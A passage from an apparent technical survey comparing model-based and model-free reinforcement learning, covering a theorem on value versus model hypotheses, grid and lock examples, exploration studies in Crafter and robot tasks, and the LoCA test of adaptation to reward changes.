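Young and colleagues begin their reply by asking why a model should generalise any better than a neural network that learns values directly from replayed data, since that network also generalises to situations it has not encountered.

A small lock illustrates one reason. Its code has two letters, each L or R. The agent enters two letters, and a light above each turns green if that letter is correct and red if it is not. The attempt then ends, with a reward of 1 for two green lights and 0 otherwise. The agent knows all of this except the code.

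The agent tries LL, and the lights turn green and red. An agent that reasons about models starts with four candidates, one for each code. Only the code LR would produce those lights, so after one failed attempt the agent knows how to open the lock.

An agent that reasons only about values also has four candidates, because each code has its own optimal action-values. It can test them with the Bellman optimality equation:

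Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

The equation sets an action's value equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. When it holds, the Q-learning correction is zero. The equation has no γ because rewards in the lock are not discounted for delay. The agent keeps every candidate that satisfies the equation on all the transitions it has recorded.

The values for the code LL fail this test because they assign 1 to having entered LL, but the green and red lights that followed are worth 0. The values for LR, RL and RR all pass because they assign 0 to having entered LL, and green-red lights are worth 0 whatever the code is. Two red lights would also have been worth 0, so the equation does not depend on the difference between green-red and red-red lights that reveals the code.

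*Leveraging Generic Problem Structure for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Young, 2024) uses longer locks of this type, adapted from work by Sun and colleagues. A ten-letter lock has 1,024 possible codes. One failed attempt leaves the model-based agent with a single candidate and the other agent with 1,023. This advantage grows without limit as the code gets longer.

The same result holds for agents that collect their own data. With 20 letters there are about a million codes, so an agent that can rule out only one code per attempt has roughly a 0.1% chance of opening the lock within 1,000 attempts. The model-based agent opens it by its second attempt.

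### The theorem

Young and colleagues' Theorem 1.1 states the general result for environments without chance events, in which every episode ends. Both agents know the rewards and know that the true environment belongs to some class of possible models. Let D be the recorded transitions. H_M(D) is the set of optimal action-value functions belonging to the models that reproduce every transition in D. H_B(D) starts from the optimal action-value functions of all the models in the class and keeps those that satisfy the Bellman equation on every transition in D. Then:

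1. H_M(D) is always contained in H_B(D), so reasoning through models never leaves more candidates.
2. For some classes of model and some data, H_M(D) is strictly smaller.
3. If the class contains every possible table of next states, the two sets are equal.

The first part follows almost directly from the definitions. Any value function in H_M(D) satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere in its own model, and that model matches the recorded transitions. The function therefore also satisfies the equation on the data, so it belongs to H_B(D).

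An example is enough to prove the second part, and the lock provides one.

For the third part, any value function in H_B(D) is optimal for some model in the class, though that model may contradict the data. We repair the model by replacing its entries for the recorded state-action pairs with the next states the agent observed. The value function satisfies the Bellman equation for the new entries, because membership in H_B(D) requires this, and for the unchanged entries as before. It is therefore optimal for the repaired model. The repaired model is also a table, so it belongs to the class, and the value function is in H_M(D).

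This repair can fail when a class has structure, as it does for the lock. Repairing the model for the code RR would give a lock that opens only on RR but shows a green first light after LL. A table can contain this combination, but the rules of the lock forbid it. Because those rules connect one entry to another, the model-based agent can learn more from the same data.

The third part also shows that van Hasselt and colleagues were right about models that treat every state-action pair separately. Learning such a model first does not let the agent conclude anything more from a fixed set of data.

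### Nine squares and two walls

The theorem deals with exact sets of functions, but a neural network never works through a list of candidates. Young and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary networks would show a similar effect in a three-by-three grid. With the labels used earlier, the columns are A to C, the rows are 1 to 3 from the bottom, and the goal is A3. Every step earns a reward of −1, so the agent should reach the goal in as few moves as possible. It can move in four directions or stand still, and it observes its own position and the locations of the goal and every wall.

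Eight of the nine squares can hold a wall. The training data always include every transition in the eight one-wall layouts. The test layouts have two walls, which leave only one way round. For example, walls in A2 and B2 are consistent with Young and colleagues' description of one test layout. An agent in A1 must then go right along the bottom row, up column C and left along the top to A3, which takes six moves.

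The decision in B1, in the middle of the bottom row, is the difficult one. The number of moves to the goal after each choice, including the choice itself, is as follows:

| Walls | Up first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| A2 only | 3 | 5 |
| B2 only | 4 | 5 |
| A2 and B2 | 6 | 5 |

When the only wall is in B2, an agent in B1 that moves up hits the wall and wastes one move, but it can then go left and up column A. Moving right takes it further from the goal. In B1, right is worse than up for every one-wall layout. The second wall closes column A, so right becomes the better move. A network that still applies the old rule in the new layout will send the agent into the wall repeatedly.

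Young and colleagues compared three agents that learned action-values with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained with Q-learning. The first agent trained its DQN on recorded transitions. The other two trained theirs on rollouts from a simple neural world model, of one step for one agent and ten for the other. The rollouts started from states in the data. Each agent had a million training steps and used the same number of transitions in each update.

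They varied how much the agents could learn about the two-wall layouts from real data and repeated each test with 30 random seeds, meaning 30 runs from different random starting conditions. An agent failed if there was any square in which most of its runs preferred a wrong action. Young and colleagues predicted the outcomes beforehand, and the results matched:

| Real data from the two-wall layouts | Recorded transitions | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
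|---|---|---|---|
| Every transition | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only the moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only the transitions from the farthest square | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

With every transition available, the model has nothing to add, and replay is enough.

The path-to-goal data contain every step of the best policy, so the density ratio is finite on every pair that policy uses. In the example layout, the data include "right" in B1 but not "up". The agent trained on recorded transitions still fails, because to choose "right" it must also estimate that "up" is worse. Its only evidence about "up" comes from one-wall layouts, where "up" was better. Replaying the recorded transitions, however often, does not correct this estimate.

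The one-step model can supply the missing transition. Given B1 and "up" in the two-wall layout, it predicts that the agent will stay in B1. This predicted transition then lowers the value of "up" to one move worse than "right". The model and the value network trained on the same data, but the model only has to have learned that a wall blocks movement into its square. That local rule holds in both layouts, whereas the better direction depends on the whole maze.

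This result shows a gap in the argument for replay. A perfect model duplicates the buffer when the agent queries it with recorded state-action pairs. But an agent that starts from recorded states can still query the model about actions it never took there.

When the data contain only transitions from the farthest square, one-step rollouts lose this advantage. In the example layout, that square is A1, and the data already include the outcomes of all five actions there, so one-step rollouts from A1 repeat what is recorded. The goal is six moves from A1, so a ten-step rollout can move right to B1 and continue to the goal entirely in imagination. Training then passes the value of reaching the goal back through squares from which the agent has no real two-wall transitions.

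Without any two-wall data, even long rollouts fail. They start from one-wall layouts and the walls do not move during a rollout, so the model is never used on two-wall mazes and the value network never trains on them. Young and colleagues point out that an agent planning at decision time could run the model from the unfamiliar layout and work out a response. They also suggest a second model that generates plausible starting states, but that model would have to produce layouts that differ from its own training data.

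Planning changed what the agent learned from its real experience but not the range of that experience, because the datasets in this experiment were fixed. It corrected the overgeneralised rule only if the data provided some starting point in the new layout.

### Mazes, buttons and an open grid

Young and colleagues next let the agents collect their own data in three environments they had designed to suit a model. ProcMaze generates a new maze, start and goal for every episode. ButtonGrid is a grid of 25 squares with several buttons that switch on or off when the agent steps on them. The agent earns a reward when all the buttons are on, so it has to avoid stepping on those it has already turned on. PanFlute, described next, is a set of pipes along which signals travel.

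All three have factored structure, meaning that the state consists of several variables and the next value of each depends on only some of the others. For instance, stepping on one button has the same effect wherever the other buttons are. A network that learns this can predict arrangements of buttons it has never seen.

The replay agent trained on 320 stored transitions per update, and the model-based agents trained on 320 imagined ones, from 32 rollouts of ten steps. Young and colleagues tried three learned models: the simple network from the nine-square maze and two models with latent states inspired by Dreamer, one categorical and one continuous with Gaussian noise. Another agent planned with the true dynamics. Training lasted either a million real steps with one update each or 100,000 steps with ten updates each.

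With a million steps, the simple and categorical models both clearly beat replay in ProcMaze and ButtonGrid once the mazes were large enough or there were enough buttons. With 100,000 steps, the simple model's lead over replay grew, but the categorical model got much worse, perhaps because it can represent more complicated dynamics and needs more data to settle on the right ones. The Gaussian model generally did poorly in both environments.

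The exceptions came in the longer training, where the simple model did much worse with one or three buttons than its results with more buttons would suggest. Young and colleagues suspect that a grid with few buttons gives the network too few examples of a button in each square. More updates per step improved the model's results in these cases, which suggests that it had not learned enough from the data it had.

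Longer rollouts were usually better. Ten-step rollouts consistently did much better than one-step rollouts in ProcMaze and PanFlute, but one-step rollouts did better in the longer ButtonGrid runs when there were few buttons.

OpenGrid removes the structure. It is an empty grid with a goal in one corner, and the agent's input marks only which square it is in, so the model can't tell from the input that neighbouring squares behave alike. It has to memorise each transition, which the replay buffer already stores without error. The simple model fell further behind replay as the grid grew, which the third part of the theorem would lead us to expect. The network's own errors add to the model's disadvantage.

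### A smoothed model that beats the perfect one

In PanFlute, each action sends a signal into the bottom of one pipe, and the signal climbs one cell per step until it reaches the end and disappears. The agent earns a reward only when every pipe has a signal at its end at once. Because the pipes have different lengths, the agent must send signals in order from the longest pipe to the shortest. With nine pipes, the chance that nine random actions form the right sequence is 1 in 9⁹, or about 1 in 387 million.

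The agents with the simple and Gaussian models beat the agent with perfect dynamics in some of the harder versions, which seems odd at first because their models could only be less accurate.

Young and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' errors. The true reward is 0 when eight of the nine pipe ends are active, just as it is when none are. In models trained for 10,000 steps, they found that the predicted reward rose more gradually, with some reward predicted when only some of the ends were active. The Gaussian model also assigned a substantial probability to all the ends becoming active when only most of them actually would. An agent training on such predictions is rewarded for partial progress, so it can learn the sequence a piece at a time. In the true environment, it gets no signal from its own actions until the whole sequence is right.

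They then saved copies of the simple model at different stages of its training, froze each copy and used it to train a new value function. Performance became near-optimal soonest with a model that had trained for an intermediate time. They measured smoothing by the reward the model predicted for six active ends, which fell as the model trained for longer. A model with very little training presumably gets too much else wrong, while one with a great deal of training comes close to the true reward and so shares its lack of guidance.

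Here the false predictions went straight into the value updates, a use of models that van Hasselt and colleagues warned about. The errors did no lasting harm because they ranked states in a helpful order, with more active ends ranked higher. The smoothing worked like an unintended exploration bonus, drawing the agent towards arrangements that random actions would rarely produce. If near misses were traps, the same smoothing would draw the agent into them, and Young and colleagues accept that it must be harmful in some environments. They do think it may help explain other results, such as DreamerV2's success at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, without any special exploration method.

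### How far the advantage extends

All these worlds are small and almost deterministic, with states made up of ones and zeros. Young and colleagues chose three of the four environments in the online tests because they have the factored structure that a model can exploit. Their networks had no built-in preference for such structure, yet the simple model found it in the nine-square maze, where it predicted the agent's position in the two-wall layouts almost perfectly. These results don't show whether a network would find equally reliable rules in camera images.

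The environments also made the reward easy to discover. In ButtonGrid, all the buttons switched on by themselves about once every 250 steps, and the other environments had similar lucky events. A model-based agent could learn from these what a reward looks like and then work out in imagination how to bring it about. A model's ability to recombine what it knows is of little use if the agent has never seen a reward. When Young and colleagues removed the lucky events, the model-based agents generally did worse, and in the longer PanFlute runs replay overtook the simple model.

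The theorem similarly assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. Young acknowledges that if it is not, or if training fails to find it, learning values directly may be better once there are enough data, because the data then describe the environment more accurately than the model does. The theorem also assumes that both agents start with the same knowledge, so a value network that happens to suit the task could still outperform a model that does not.

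MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and promising moves. In the lock, green-red and red-red lights have the same value and lead to the same reward, so training a model only on such quantities does little to make it distinguish them. Young and colleagues therefore doubt that agents of this kind get the full benefit of having a model, and they cite evidence that MuZero learns from less data when it is trained to predict additional things.

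*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence from a much larger problem that values generalise badly to untried actions, as they did in square B1. The researchers trained a model-free agent to make a simulated dog walk, and measured the value network's error on the 5% of transitions they had kept out of training. They then returned the simulator to the same states, let the agent's current policy choose the action and measured the error again. The error was larger on the held-out transitions than on the training data, and larger still on the newly chosen actions. The agent nevertheless used its estimates for such actions in every update, and it overestimated values more when the researchers increased the number of updates per real step.

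Voelcker and colleagues used a remedy similar to the one-step rollouts in the maze. In each training batch, they replaced 5% of the real transitions with predicted ones that started from the same states but used the action the current policy would take. They expected the model to be more reliable than the value network for these actions, because the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimated values and so tends to choose ones whose values are overestimated. The model's errors don't depend on that training in the same way. With this small share of imagined data, the agent could make many updates per real step without the periodic restarts that other methods rely on, and it performed competitively on the hardest tasks in a standard set of simulated bodies. They kept the rest of each batch real to limit the harm from model errors in continuous control.

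## Exploring Crafter and robot arms without rewards

The data in the nine-square maze were fixed in advance, but in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) let their agents gather their own. They first trained a model-based and a model-free agent with the same reward for novelty and no task. Then they fine-tuned the agents by continuing training from the saved networks with task rewards.

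The model-based agent was MuZero with an extra training objective, self-predictive representations (SPR), which trains the model to predict its own future hidden states. The model-free agent used Q-learning with the same image encoder and output layers. It unrolled its network for one step to compute action-values and did not use tree search.

Most of the experiments used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that Hafner (2021) designed to test many abilities in one environment. Every episode has a newly generated world and 22 possible achievements. Some achievements depend on others; for example, the agent needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to collect stone. In the task phase, the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and it has to eat and drink to stay alive.

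### Random network distillation

Counting visits does not work in Crafter either, because an agent there rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the count with a prediction problem. It uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation o into a list of numbers z. The second learns to predict that list from the same observation. If its prediction is ẑ, the error is

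e = (z − ẑ)²

Suppose the fixed network turns an image of a cave into the numbers 0.7 and −0.2. These numbers have no meaning, but they are always the same for that image. If the second network predicts 0.1 and 0.3, the error is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. After training on the image, it might predict 0.69 and −0.21, with an error of 0.0002. The error is therefore large for images unlike any the agent has seen and small for those that match or resemble images it has seen.

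The screen that shows 0 or 1 at random does not trap RND, because the second network only has to learn the fixed network's output for two images. A stream of new images could still keep the error high.

Walker and colleagues subtracted a running average from the error and divided the result by the running standard deviation. If recent errors average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an observation with an error of 0.6 earns a bonus of 2, and one with an error of 0.3 earns −1. The agent therefore loses reward by staying in familiar places, and the bonus doesn't fade simply because all the errors shrink.

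MuZero receives this novelty reward in place of the task reward. The model learns to predict how much novelty will follow each action, and the tree search looks for action sequences that lead to more of it. As in Plan2Explore, the agent can plan a route to an unfamiliar place. The model-free agent instead learns action-values from the novelty it has measured.

Both agents explored Crafter for 150 million steps without any reward for unlocking achievements. Walker and colleagues compared their success rates, the share of episodes in which each agent unlocked a given achievement. MuZero did significantly better, both on average and on individual achievements. Planning had widened the range of experience that MuZero gathered.

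### Four ways to explore and learn

The researchers then fine-tuned each explorer for a million steps, either as a model-based agent or as a model-free one, which gave four combinations. When the agent type changed between phases, only the image encoder and the output layers carried over, because the model-free agent has no equivalent of MuZero's dynamics model. A model-based agent that started from the model-free explorer had to learn its dynamics model from scratch. A fifth agent, also model-based, had no exploration phase.

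| Exploration | Fine-tuning | Crafter score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The two measures rank the agents differently. The reward is what the agent earns at the end of the million steps. The score uses the success rate s of each achievement, in percent, over the whole of fine-tuning:

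S = exp((1/N) × Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1

N is the number of achievements. The score is a geometric mean, which favours a broad range of skills. With only two achievements, an agent that always unlocked one and never the other would score √(101 × 1) − 1, or about 9, while an agent that unlocked each half the time would score 50, although both would earn an average reward of 1 per episode. The score also favours an agent that does well from the start, because early episodes count as much as late ones. This probably explains why the agent trained from scratch has the lowest score but a higher final reward than both agents with model-free fine-tuning.

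The agent that used MuZero throughout clearly did best on both measures, and its advantage was largest on the more advanced achievements, especially those involving stone. The other results are harder to interpret, and the paper's text does not quite match its table. Walker and colleagues write that the fully model-free agent did worst, but it comes third of the four pre-trained agents on both measures. They also write that model-based exploration gave the model-free learner no improvement over model-free exploration. That is true of the reward, which fell from 6.9 to 5.0, but the score rose from 6.7 to 8.8.

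The winning agent also did slightly better than DreamerV3, which scored 14.5, with a reward of 11.7, without pre-training. But DreamerV3 had used only a million steps, while MuZero had explored for another 150 million. Human experts scored 50.5, with a reward of 14.3. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu et al., 2025) has since reported a model-based agent that earned 67.4% of the maximum reward after a million steps in Craftax-classic, a faster version of the game, against 65.0% for humans. On the same scale, the pre-trained MuZero's reward of 12.7 is about 58%.

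### What the explorer passed on

To find out which parts of the explorer were useful, Walker and colleagues reset them one group at a time before fine-tuning. Resetting the output layers attached to the dynamics model reduced performance a little, and resetting the dynamics model as well reduced it further. Performance dropped again when they reset the policy prior, which guides the tree search toward promising moves. Resetting the layers that predict reward and value for the current state made no apparent difference. This is unsurprising because those layers had learned to predict novelty, which the task no longer rewarded.

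Both the dynamics model and the policy prior therefore contained useful knowledge. The prior's contribution suggests that coverage also matters during fine-tuning. A policy trained to seek novelty tends to try varied actions and reach distant places, so the agent finds task rewards earlier than it would by acting at random. Walker and colleagues suggest that methods such as Plan2Explore, which transfer only the model, could benefit from keeping the policy too.

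They repeated the experiment in RoboDesk, where a simulated robot arm works at a desk with a fixed set of objects. The agents saw only camera images and earned rewards only for completing a task. The dynamics and objects were the same in both phases, so only the task shifted. After fine-tuning on nine tasks, the agent with model-based exploration consistently beat the one with model-free exploration. It also learned faster than MuZero trained from scratch, particularly on difficult tasks such as lifting a ball or putting a block on a shelf, but reached about the same final performance. The researchers lacked the resources to test model-free fine-tuning.

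The explorer's success at a task before fine-tuning did not predict how much the exploration phase helped with that task. So the agent had presumably learned something more general about the arm and the objects, rather than simply practising the tasks by accident.

Meta-World was a harder test. It also has a simulated robot arm, but the agents explored in ten environments and then learned tasks in five others with unfamiliar objects. The agent that was model-based in both phases did better than the other pre-trained agents, but it had only a small advantage over MuZero trained from scratch, and only for about the first 20 million of roughly 85 million frames. The model-free agents did worse than the one trained from scratch. What the explorer had learned about how the arm moves still applied, but it had no data on the new objects, and learning about the arm alone evidently helped little.

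### A model without an exploration phase

An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggested why a model trained on tasks might transfer badly. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero and a closely matched Q-learning agent with task rewards from the start. They first used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames and then played levels they had never seen. Scores run from 0, the minimum for a game, to 1, the maximum.

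The Q-learning agent averaged 0.36. When trained to predict rewards and values five steps ahead, without using those predictions to plan, it reached 0.45. Full MuZero reached 0.50. Nearly two thirds of MuZero's advantage therefore came from learning a model, which seems to have improved the network's internal description of the game, and the rest came with planning.

MuZero did better still when its model had to predict more than rewards, values and moves. Training it to reconstruct the image raised the score to 0.57, SPR raised it to 0.64, and training it to tell true future frames from unrelated ones raised it to 0.63. In the game Chaser, ordinary MuZero could locate the player's character precisely only in the current frame, while the version with image reconstruction could predict its position several steps ahead. This supports the doubts that Young and colleagues later raised about models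 that learn only what the current task requires.

These extra objectives depended on varied data, since a model has to see enough different walls to learn that walls in general block movement. They barely improved the test score with only ten training levels but made a large difference with 100 or more.

Meta-World produced a less encouraging result when the reward changed. The agents trained on either 10 or 45 tasks, then attempted new ones, first without further training and then after 10 million frames of fine-tuning. The figures are success rates:

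| Tasks | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, no further training | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, no further training | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

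After training on ten tasks, MuZero was far better than Q-learning at new tasks but still failed about three times in four. After training on 45 tasks and fine-tuning, the two agents were nearly equal. Image reconstruction gave the highest final success rates, although Anand and colleagues found no benefit from it in total regret over fine-tuning.

They offered several explanations. The training data came from agents pursuing the training tasks, so the model might be inaccurate elsewhere. The model might also have represented mainly the features that mattered for those tasks. And even an agent with a perfect model of the dynamics has to explore to discover what the new task rewards. They suggested addressing the first problem with an exploratory phase before training, which Walker and colleagues later tested. The exploration phase helped so little in Meta-World that biased data cannot have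 been the only obstacle, but the two studies are hard to compare directly because the later one also used rarer rewards.

MuZero and Q-learning also explored differently in the earlier study. MuZero chose its actions by tree search, while the Q-learning agent mostly took the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Part of MuZero's advantage may therefore have come from the data it collected.

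### Better exploration without a model

Exploration can improve generalisation even without a model. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrated this in a five-by-five grid. During training the agent always starts in a corner four moves along the edge from the goal. In the test it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away.

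They compared two Q-learning agents that stored their values in a table. One explored with occasional random actions. The other picked the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(ln t / N(s, a))

where t is the total number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and c sets the strength of exploration. After 10,000 steps with c at 1, the bonus is about 3.0 for an action the agent has tried once and 0.3 for one it has tried 100 times.

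Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start, but over 100 runs only the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route from the new start. A table can't generalise from one square to another, so the whole difference came from coverage. The best policy for training stays on one edge of the grid and never makes the moves at the far corner where the test begins, so the density ratio for those moves is infinite. The agent with the bonus had tried them even though it never needed them in training.

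Jiang and colleagues developed a model-free method for exploring from images, called Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). Several output layers each predict a range of possible returns for every action, and the agent favours actions on which these predictions disagree. The method separates this disagreement from randomness in the returns. If two layers each predict that the return is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the outcome is uncertain but the predictions agree, so there is no reason to explore. If one layer predicts 0 with certainty and the other predicts 10 with certainty, the combined predictions have the same spread, but more data would settle which layer is right.

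Separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters in games with generated levels, because the same image can lead to different returns in different levels and the agent can't tell which level it is in. Rewarding the agent for both kinds together made it do much worse on the test levels. Across the Procgen games, EDE, which separates them, achieved almost three times the median score of the method it was built on.

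In Crafter, they took an existing version of Rainbow and changed only how it explored. After a million steps, its score rose from 4.3 to 11.7. DreamerV2, a model-based agent, scored 10.0 in the same number of steps. The fully model-free agent in the study by Walker and colleagues scored only 6.7, even after 150 million steps of exploration. The agents differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to exploration alone, but a model is clearly not necessary for a score in this range. (EDE's extra output layers also train the shared image encoder, so even the comparison with Rainbow may not be purely about data.)

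Unlike the agent in the five-by-five grid, an agent facing a new Procgen level cannot have visited every test state during training. *Explore-Go*, a method that begins training episodes with a phase of pure exploration, addresses this harder case. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) argues that visiting more of the training levels helps in new levels because it works like data augmentation, which means training a network on varied copies of its examples. The network has to handle more situations, so it becomes less likely to rely on a pattern that holds only along the best route. The benefit is smaller when the agent's value estimates for the additional states are inaccurate.

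That condition suggests how a model and exploration could help each other. As with the simulated dog, a model's predicted transitions might improve the value estimates, as long as the model is accurate in the states that exploration adds. Exploration also has to reach useful states. *Explore-Go* (2024) used a separate RND agent to explore in its Procgen tests, and the researchers suspected that this agent had explored poorly.

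### How to separate coverage from the model

Walker and colleagues changed several things at once, because their model-based explorer collected different data, trained a different image encoder and policy, and learned a dynamics model. The resets show that the dynamics model was useful, since all the agents in that comparison came from the same explorer, but they don't show how useful the wider coverage was. Fine-tuning started from the explorer's network weights and did not use its recorded transitions, so the model-free learner never trained on MuZero's exploration data.

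For a cleaner experiment, researchers could save the transitions from both explorers and train both kinds of learner on each set, with the same number of updates. The advantage would come from coverage if MuZero's data helped both learners equally, and from the model if the model-based learner did better by the same margin on both datasets. If only the model-based learner trained on MuZero's data had a large advantage, the model would be useful only with the wider data. Researchers could then reset the policy separately to check whether it helped by encoding knowledge or by collecting better data during fine-tuning.

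This experiment would need a direct measure of coverage, such as density ratios for a policy that solves the new task. Achievements are a poor substitute, since an agent can visit a useful state without unlocking one. An agent that learns only from data collected by another agent also cannot test its mistakes in the environment, and this may hurt one type of learner more than the other. Some runs would therefore have to allow further exploration and give both learners the same new transitions.

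### Tests with DreamerV3

Newer studies change the novelty reward but keep the type of agent fixed. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Ferrao and Cunha, 2025) adds an intrinsic reward based on changes in the environment to DreamerV3 and to IMPALA, a model-free agent. The added reward could improve DreamerV3's returns in Crafter, but it reduced them in Minigrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. So even with the same world model, a bonus that helps in one environment may distract the agent in another.

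The largest comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 intrinsic rewards in agents based on DreamerV3. The intrinsic reward affected the world model only through the experience the agent collected, so the comparison comes close to varying coverage alone. In Craftax, the agents explored for 5 million steps. The researchers then discarded the policy and the value and reward predictors, kept the world model and the stored experience, and trained the agents on the game's rewards for another 500,000 steps.

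The best agent measured novelty by multiplying the RND error, which reflects everything the agent has ever seen, by a measure of how much the current state differs from other recent ones. Its final return was 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch for 500,000 steps. Several other intrinsic rewards, including many for learning distinguishable skills, gave no benefit in Craftax, although they had beaten random exploration in simulated bodies. The same learning method therefore produced models that differed greatly in value, depending on the data.

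Since this agent started with a new policy, its advantage cannot have come from a policy prior. It could have come from the model or the stored experience. A model-free agent with access to the same experience would have helped distinguish the two, but the study did not include one.

An agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same return. The pre-trained agent had used 5.5 million including its exploration, so for a single task the exploration phase used more steps than it saved. Two tasks would make up for the exploration if each saved the same 2.6 million steps. MuZero's 150 million steps would be much harder to recover.

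*InDRiVE* (2025) applies a similar procedure to simulated driving and tests the agent in towns it never explored. It usually freezes the dynamics model during fine-tuning, which makes it a stricter test of what the agent learned while exploring, because new experience cannot fill gaps left by exploration.

Keller and colleagues also varied how long a task policy trained inside the frozen world model before collecting new data. For a simulated walking body, more imagined training improved both the policy's immediate performance and its later learning. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved immediate performance but made later learning worse. With 500,000 updates, immediate performance stopped improving and later learning got even worse. The researchers suspect that the model was accurate in familiar situations but poor at predicting the transitions needed for further progress.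 A policy that trains longer in such a model relies more on what the model already covers, and may then collect less of the experience that would improve the model.

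## Adapting after a reward or a robot's dynamics change

The agents in the previous section explored first and learned a task afterwards, and the researchers decided when the task began. In long-term use, a reward can shrink or a motor can weaken without warning while the agent is working, and part of what the agent has learned and stored then becomes false. Sutton's mazes posed this problem for agents with a separate table entry for each action in each square. The problem is harder for a neural network, because training that corrects one prediction can make others less accurate.

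### A small change that reverses the best policy

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which measures whether an agent can work out how a change affects places it has not visited since the change. Neuroscientists use similar tests to tell whether a person or a rodent is planning ahead or acting from habit.

The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching either one ends the episode, and all other steps earn nothing. Training has three phases:

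1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. Episodes start anywhere, and the agent trains until it has learned the task.
2. T1 now pays only 1. Every episode starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave, so it sees the new reward but nothing of the world outside.
3. T1 still pays 1, and episodes start anywhere again.

The original grid is 25 squares long and 4 wide. Its γ is 0.97, so each additional move reduces the discounted value of a future reward by 3%. At first, T1 is the better destination unless it is at least 23 moves further away than T2, because 4 × 0.97²³ is just under 2. After the change, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 moves further away than T1. Changing one reward therefore reverses the best direction in almost every square.

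This is a task shift, and the agent has all the information it needs to adapt. It could learn the way to T2 in phase 1, and it observes the new reward at T1 in phase 2. The experimenters start phase 1 episodes all over the grid, which gives the agent the coverage it would normally have to get by exploring.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested their agents during phase 3, from starting points about halfway between the two ends. For each test, they multiplied the share of episodes in which the agent failed to reach T2 in time by the number of training steps between tests. The sum of these products is the LoCA regret. An agent that fails every time for 2,000 steps and then always succeeds has a LoCA regret of 2,000.

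An agent that learned a table of the environment and recalculated all its values at every step scored 0, even when it learned the table with a tenth of the usual step size. Q-learning scored about 39,500, and Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that passes each reward back along the agent's recent path, scored about 14,900.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) turned the measurement into a yes-or-no test. They argued that most agents can adapt in phase 3, when they see the whole environment again, so how long they take to adapt reveals little about planning. They instead tested the agent from starting points throughout the environment while it was still training in the zone around T1. To pass, an agent must achieve a near-optimal return in both phases 1 and 2.

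### Three planners, one of which adapts

Wan and colleagues gave this test to three agents with tabular models, in a version of the grid where a quarter of all moves go in a random direction. After each real step, an agent makes one planning update to the value V(s) of a single state. With a model that predicts one step ahead, the update is

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

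For every action, the agent adds the predicted reward to the discounted average value of the possible next states, and it keeps the highest total. The agents differed in how far ahead the model predicted and which state they updated:

| Model predicts | State updated | Adapts to the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | Chosen at random | Yes |
| One step ahead | The current state | No |
| Two steps ahead | Chosen at random | No |

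All three learned the first task about equally well, so testing them on a single task would not have shown a difference. Updating random states with a one-step model works because the updates also reach squares the agent has not visited since the change. The lower reward at T1 reduces the values of the squares next to it, and later updates spread the reduction across the grid.

An agent that updates only its current state never leaves the zone in phase 2, so the values outside it don't change. Suppose square X lies just outside the zone, four moves from T1, and square Y lies one move further out. Ignoring the random moves, the old values are 4 × 0.97³ = 3.65 for X and 3.54 for Y. Training in phase 2 lowers the value of the nearest square inside the zone to 0.97², or 0.94. The agent now prefers to move from X to Y, and then from Y back to X.

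Both unsuccessful planners mostly moved back and forth in this way and received no reward. Sarsa(λ) got a higher return than either by continuing to T1 and collecting its reward of 1.

The two-step model fails because it predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action, which depends on the old policy that chose the second step. Suppose T1 is on the right and T2 is on the left. In phase 1, an agent that stepped left usually stepped right on its next move, so the model learned that moving left leads back to the same square. Planning with that prediction won't find the way to T2, and the agent gathers no data on the left in phase 2 that could correct it.

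Van Seijen and colleagues had already found a trade-off in such models. They compared tabular models that predicted one, two and five steps ahead. Without any earlier training, longer predictions helped the agents learn, reducing regret from about 43,000 with one step to 40,300 with two and 34,500 with five. But in the LoCA test, regret rose from about 1,700 to 24,900 and 34,800.

### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

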